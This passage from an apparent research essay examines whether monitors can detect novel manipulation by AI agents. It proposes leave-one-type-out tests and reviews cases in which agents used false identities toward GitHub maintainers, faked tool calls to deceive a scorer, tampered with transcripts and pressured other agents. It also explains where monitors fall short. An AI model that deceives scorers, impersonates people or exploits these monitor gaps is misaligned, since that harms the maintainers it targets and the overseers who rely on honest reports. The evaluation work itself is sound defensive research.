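Competition could help agents find methods that the designers did not imagine. Before their main experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade others, and the most effective advanced to the next round. In the main experiment, ordinary workers moved opinions by 4.7 points. People from the tournament moved them by 7.2, though they also had more practice and better pay. An operator could run a similar tournament among agents and study how the winners succeeded.

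A simulation can still give wrong results, because its maintainers may be easier or harder to fool than real ones and the agents may notice that the setting is artificial. AISI found mixed evidence on whether its agents thought they were in a fictional scenario. Finding one method that works on simulated reviewers also doesn't show how many others remain undiscovered.

### A test with whole types withheld

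A monitor's score on familiar types of manipulation doesn't measure how well it would detect a new type. To measure that, researchers have to leave at least one whole type out of the monitor's training and then test the monitor on it.

The researchers would first sort manipulation by how it works, for instance false identities, appeals to a promise, fabricated agreement, floods of unchecked claims, and forged records. They would train the monitor on four of these types, set its threshold using harmless runs, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each type had been left out of training once. The harmless runs must include unfamiliar tasks, honest persuasion, and genuine urgency, or the test will not reveal the false alarms these cause. For every alarm, the researchers would record whether it came before the attempt, before the target changed its mind, or before the target acted.

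Results for each type matter more than the average. A monitor with a recall of 90% on four withheld types and 10% on the fifth averages 74%, but a manipulator that happened upon the fifth would go undetected 90% of the time. The number of types also limits what the test can show. If the five were a random sample of all possible types, a monitor that recognised all of them could still fail on up to 45% of types, by the same calculation as for five clean runs. With 30 types, the limit would be about 10%. Types that researchers can think of are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

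Two kinds of leakage can inflate a monitor's test results. If the researchers create every example by secretly instructing an agent to manipulate, the monitor may learn to recognise the instruction rather than the manipulation, as happened with the collusion probes. The monitor's underlying language model may also have been trained on descriptions of the withheld type, even if the researchers gave it no examples. One remedy is to test the monitor on incidents that happened after the developer finished training that model.

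Researchers studying collusion have run parts of such a test. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee votes. The probes gave mixed results in other settings and transferred only partly to agents that nobody had told to collude. These tests changed the setting or left out the instruction, but the behaviour was always collusion, so the results are encouraging about new settings but provide little evidence about new kinds of manipulation.

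METR's two searches are a small, unplanned example of the harder case. The first search was for deception in general, but it did not cover faked tool calls and missed them.

### Do new forms share warning signs?

The recorded cases only partly support the argument that monitors can cope with new kinds of manipulation because the preparation looks similar even when the method differs. A manipulator may hide what it is doing, probe for weaknesses, or adopt a goal that its operator did not set. A monitor could watch for these signs without knowing what manipulation will follow.

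| Case | Secrecy | Probing | Adopted goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to sacrifice a run | No, the messages were open to every agent on the board | Yes, agents tested the shared service before using it as a board | Yes, helping the "collective" |
| False identities on GitHub | Yes | Yes, the agent researched the maintainers | No, it was pursuing its assigned task |
| Faked tool calls | Yes, to deceive the scorer | Yes, in many small trials | Partly, since agents shared the method with others |
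| AI persuasion of study participants | Not needed | Not needed | No, the researchers set the goal |

Probing gave the most useful lead time. On the afternoon of 9 July, an agent showed the board how to add false text to a command's output. About a day and a half later, agents could replace the command itself. METR found only small, obvious trials up to 13 July, so anyone who recognised the first one could have acted before the agents used the technique to deceive the scorer.

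However, many agents showed the precursor without going further. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% are known to have faked a tool call. If all the agents that faked a call had also expressed interest, an alarm for every interested agent would have been correct about a third of the time. Under an earlier, looser definition, about half of the agents were interested, which would reduce the figure to about 15%. All of these agents had already found the illicit board, so the alarm would be less precise among ordinary agents, where faking would be much rarer.

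Secrecy is not a reliable sign of manipulation, because an agent may propose it openly. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A monitor looking only for concealment would have missed the plan, which was visible on the board before any email was sent.

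The opposing argument starts from statistics. A monitor compares observed behavior with what harm would look like, so nobody can tune it to detect a form of harm they can't describe, and no single test is best against every possible form. The second part of the argument is that harmless new behavior can look the same as manipulation, and the accidental impersonation and the signed messages support this.

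This argument rules out a guarantee, but some warnings can still be useful. AISI's alert led to the discovery of a kind of behaviour that AISI had not anticipated. However, AISI gives no count of false alarms, and one success is not enough to estimate how often such monitoring would miss a quieter agent. On present evidence, operators can use precursors to learn which technical tricks agents are working on. There is much less reason to expect precursors to reveal ordinary persuasion, which may involve neither secrecy nor probing.

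Some protections work even when nobody recognises the manipulation. An agent can press a maintainer in many ways, but it still needs the maintainer's approval to succeed. An organisation can require an independent check of the code before anyone approves it, however convincing the request. In AISI's case, a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. Limiting the length and speed of messages also helps without anyone having to decide which messages are manipulative. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, this removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, although the AI still changed opinions about as much as they did. AISI warns that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, not on a technical barrier.
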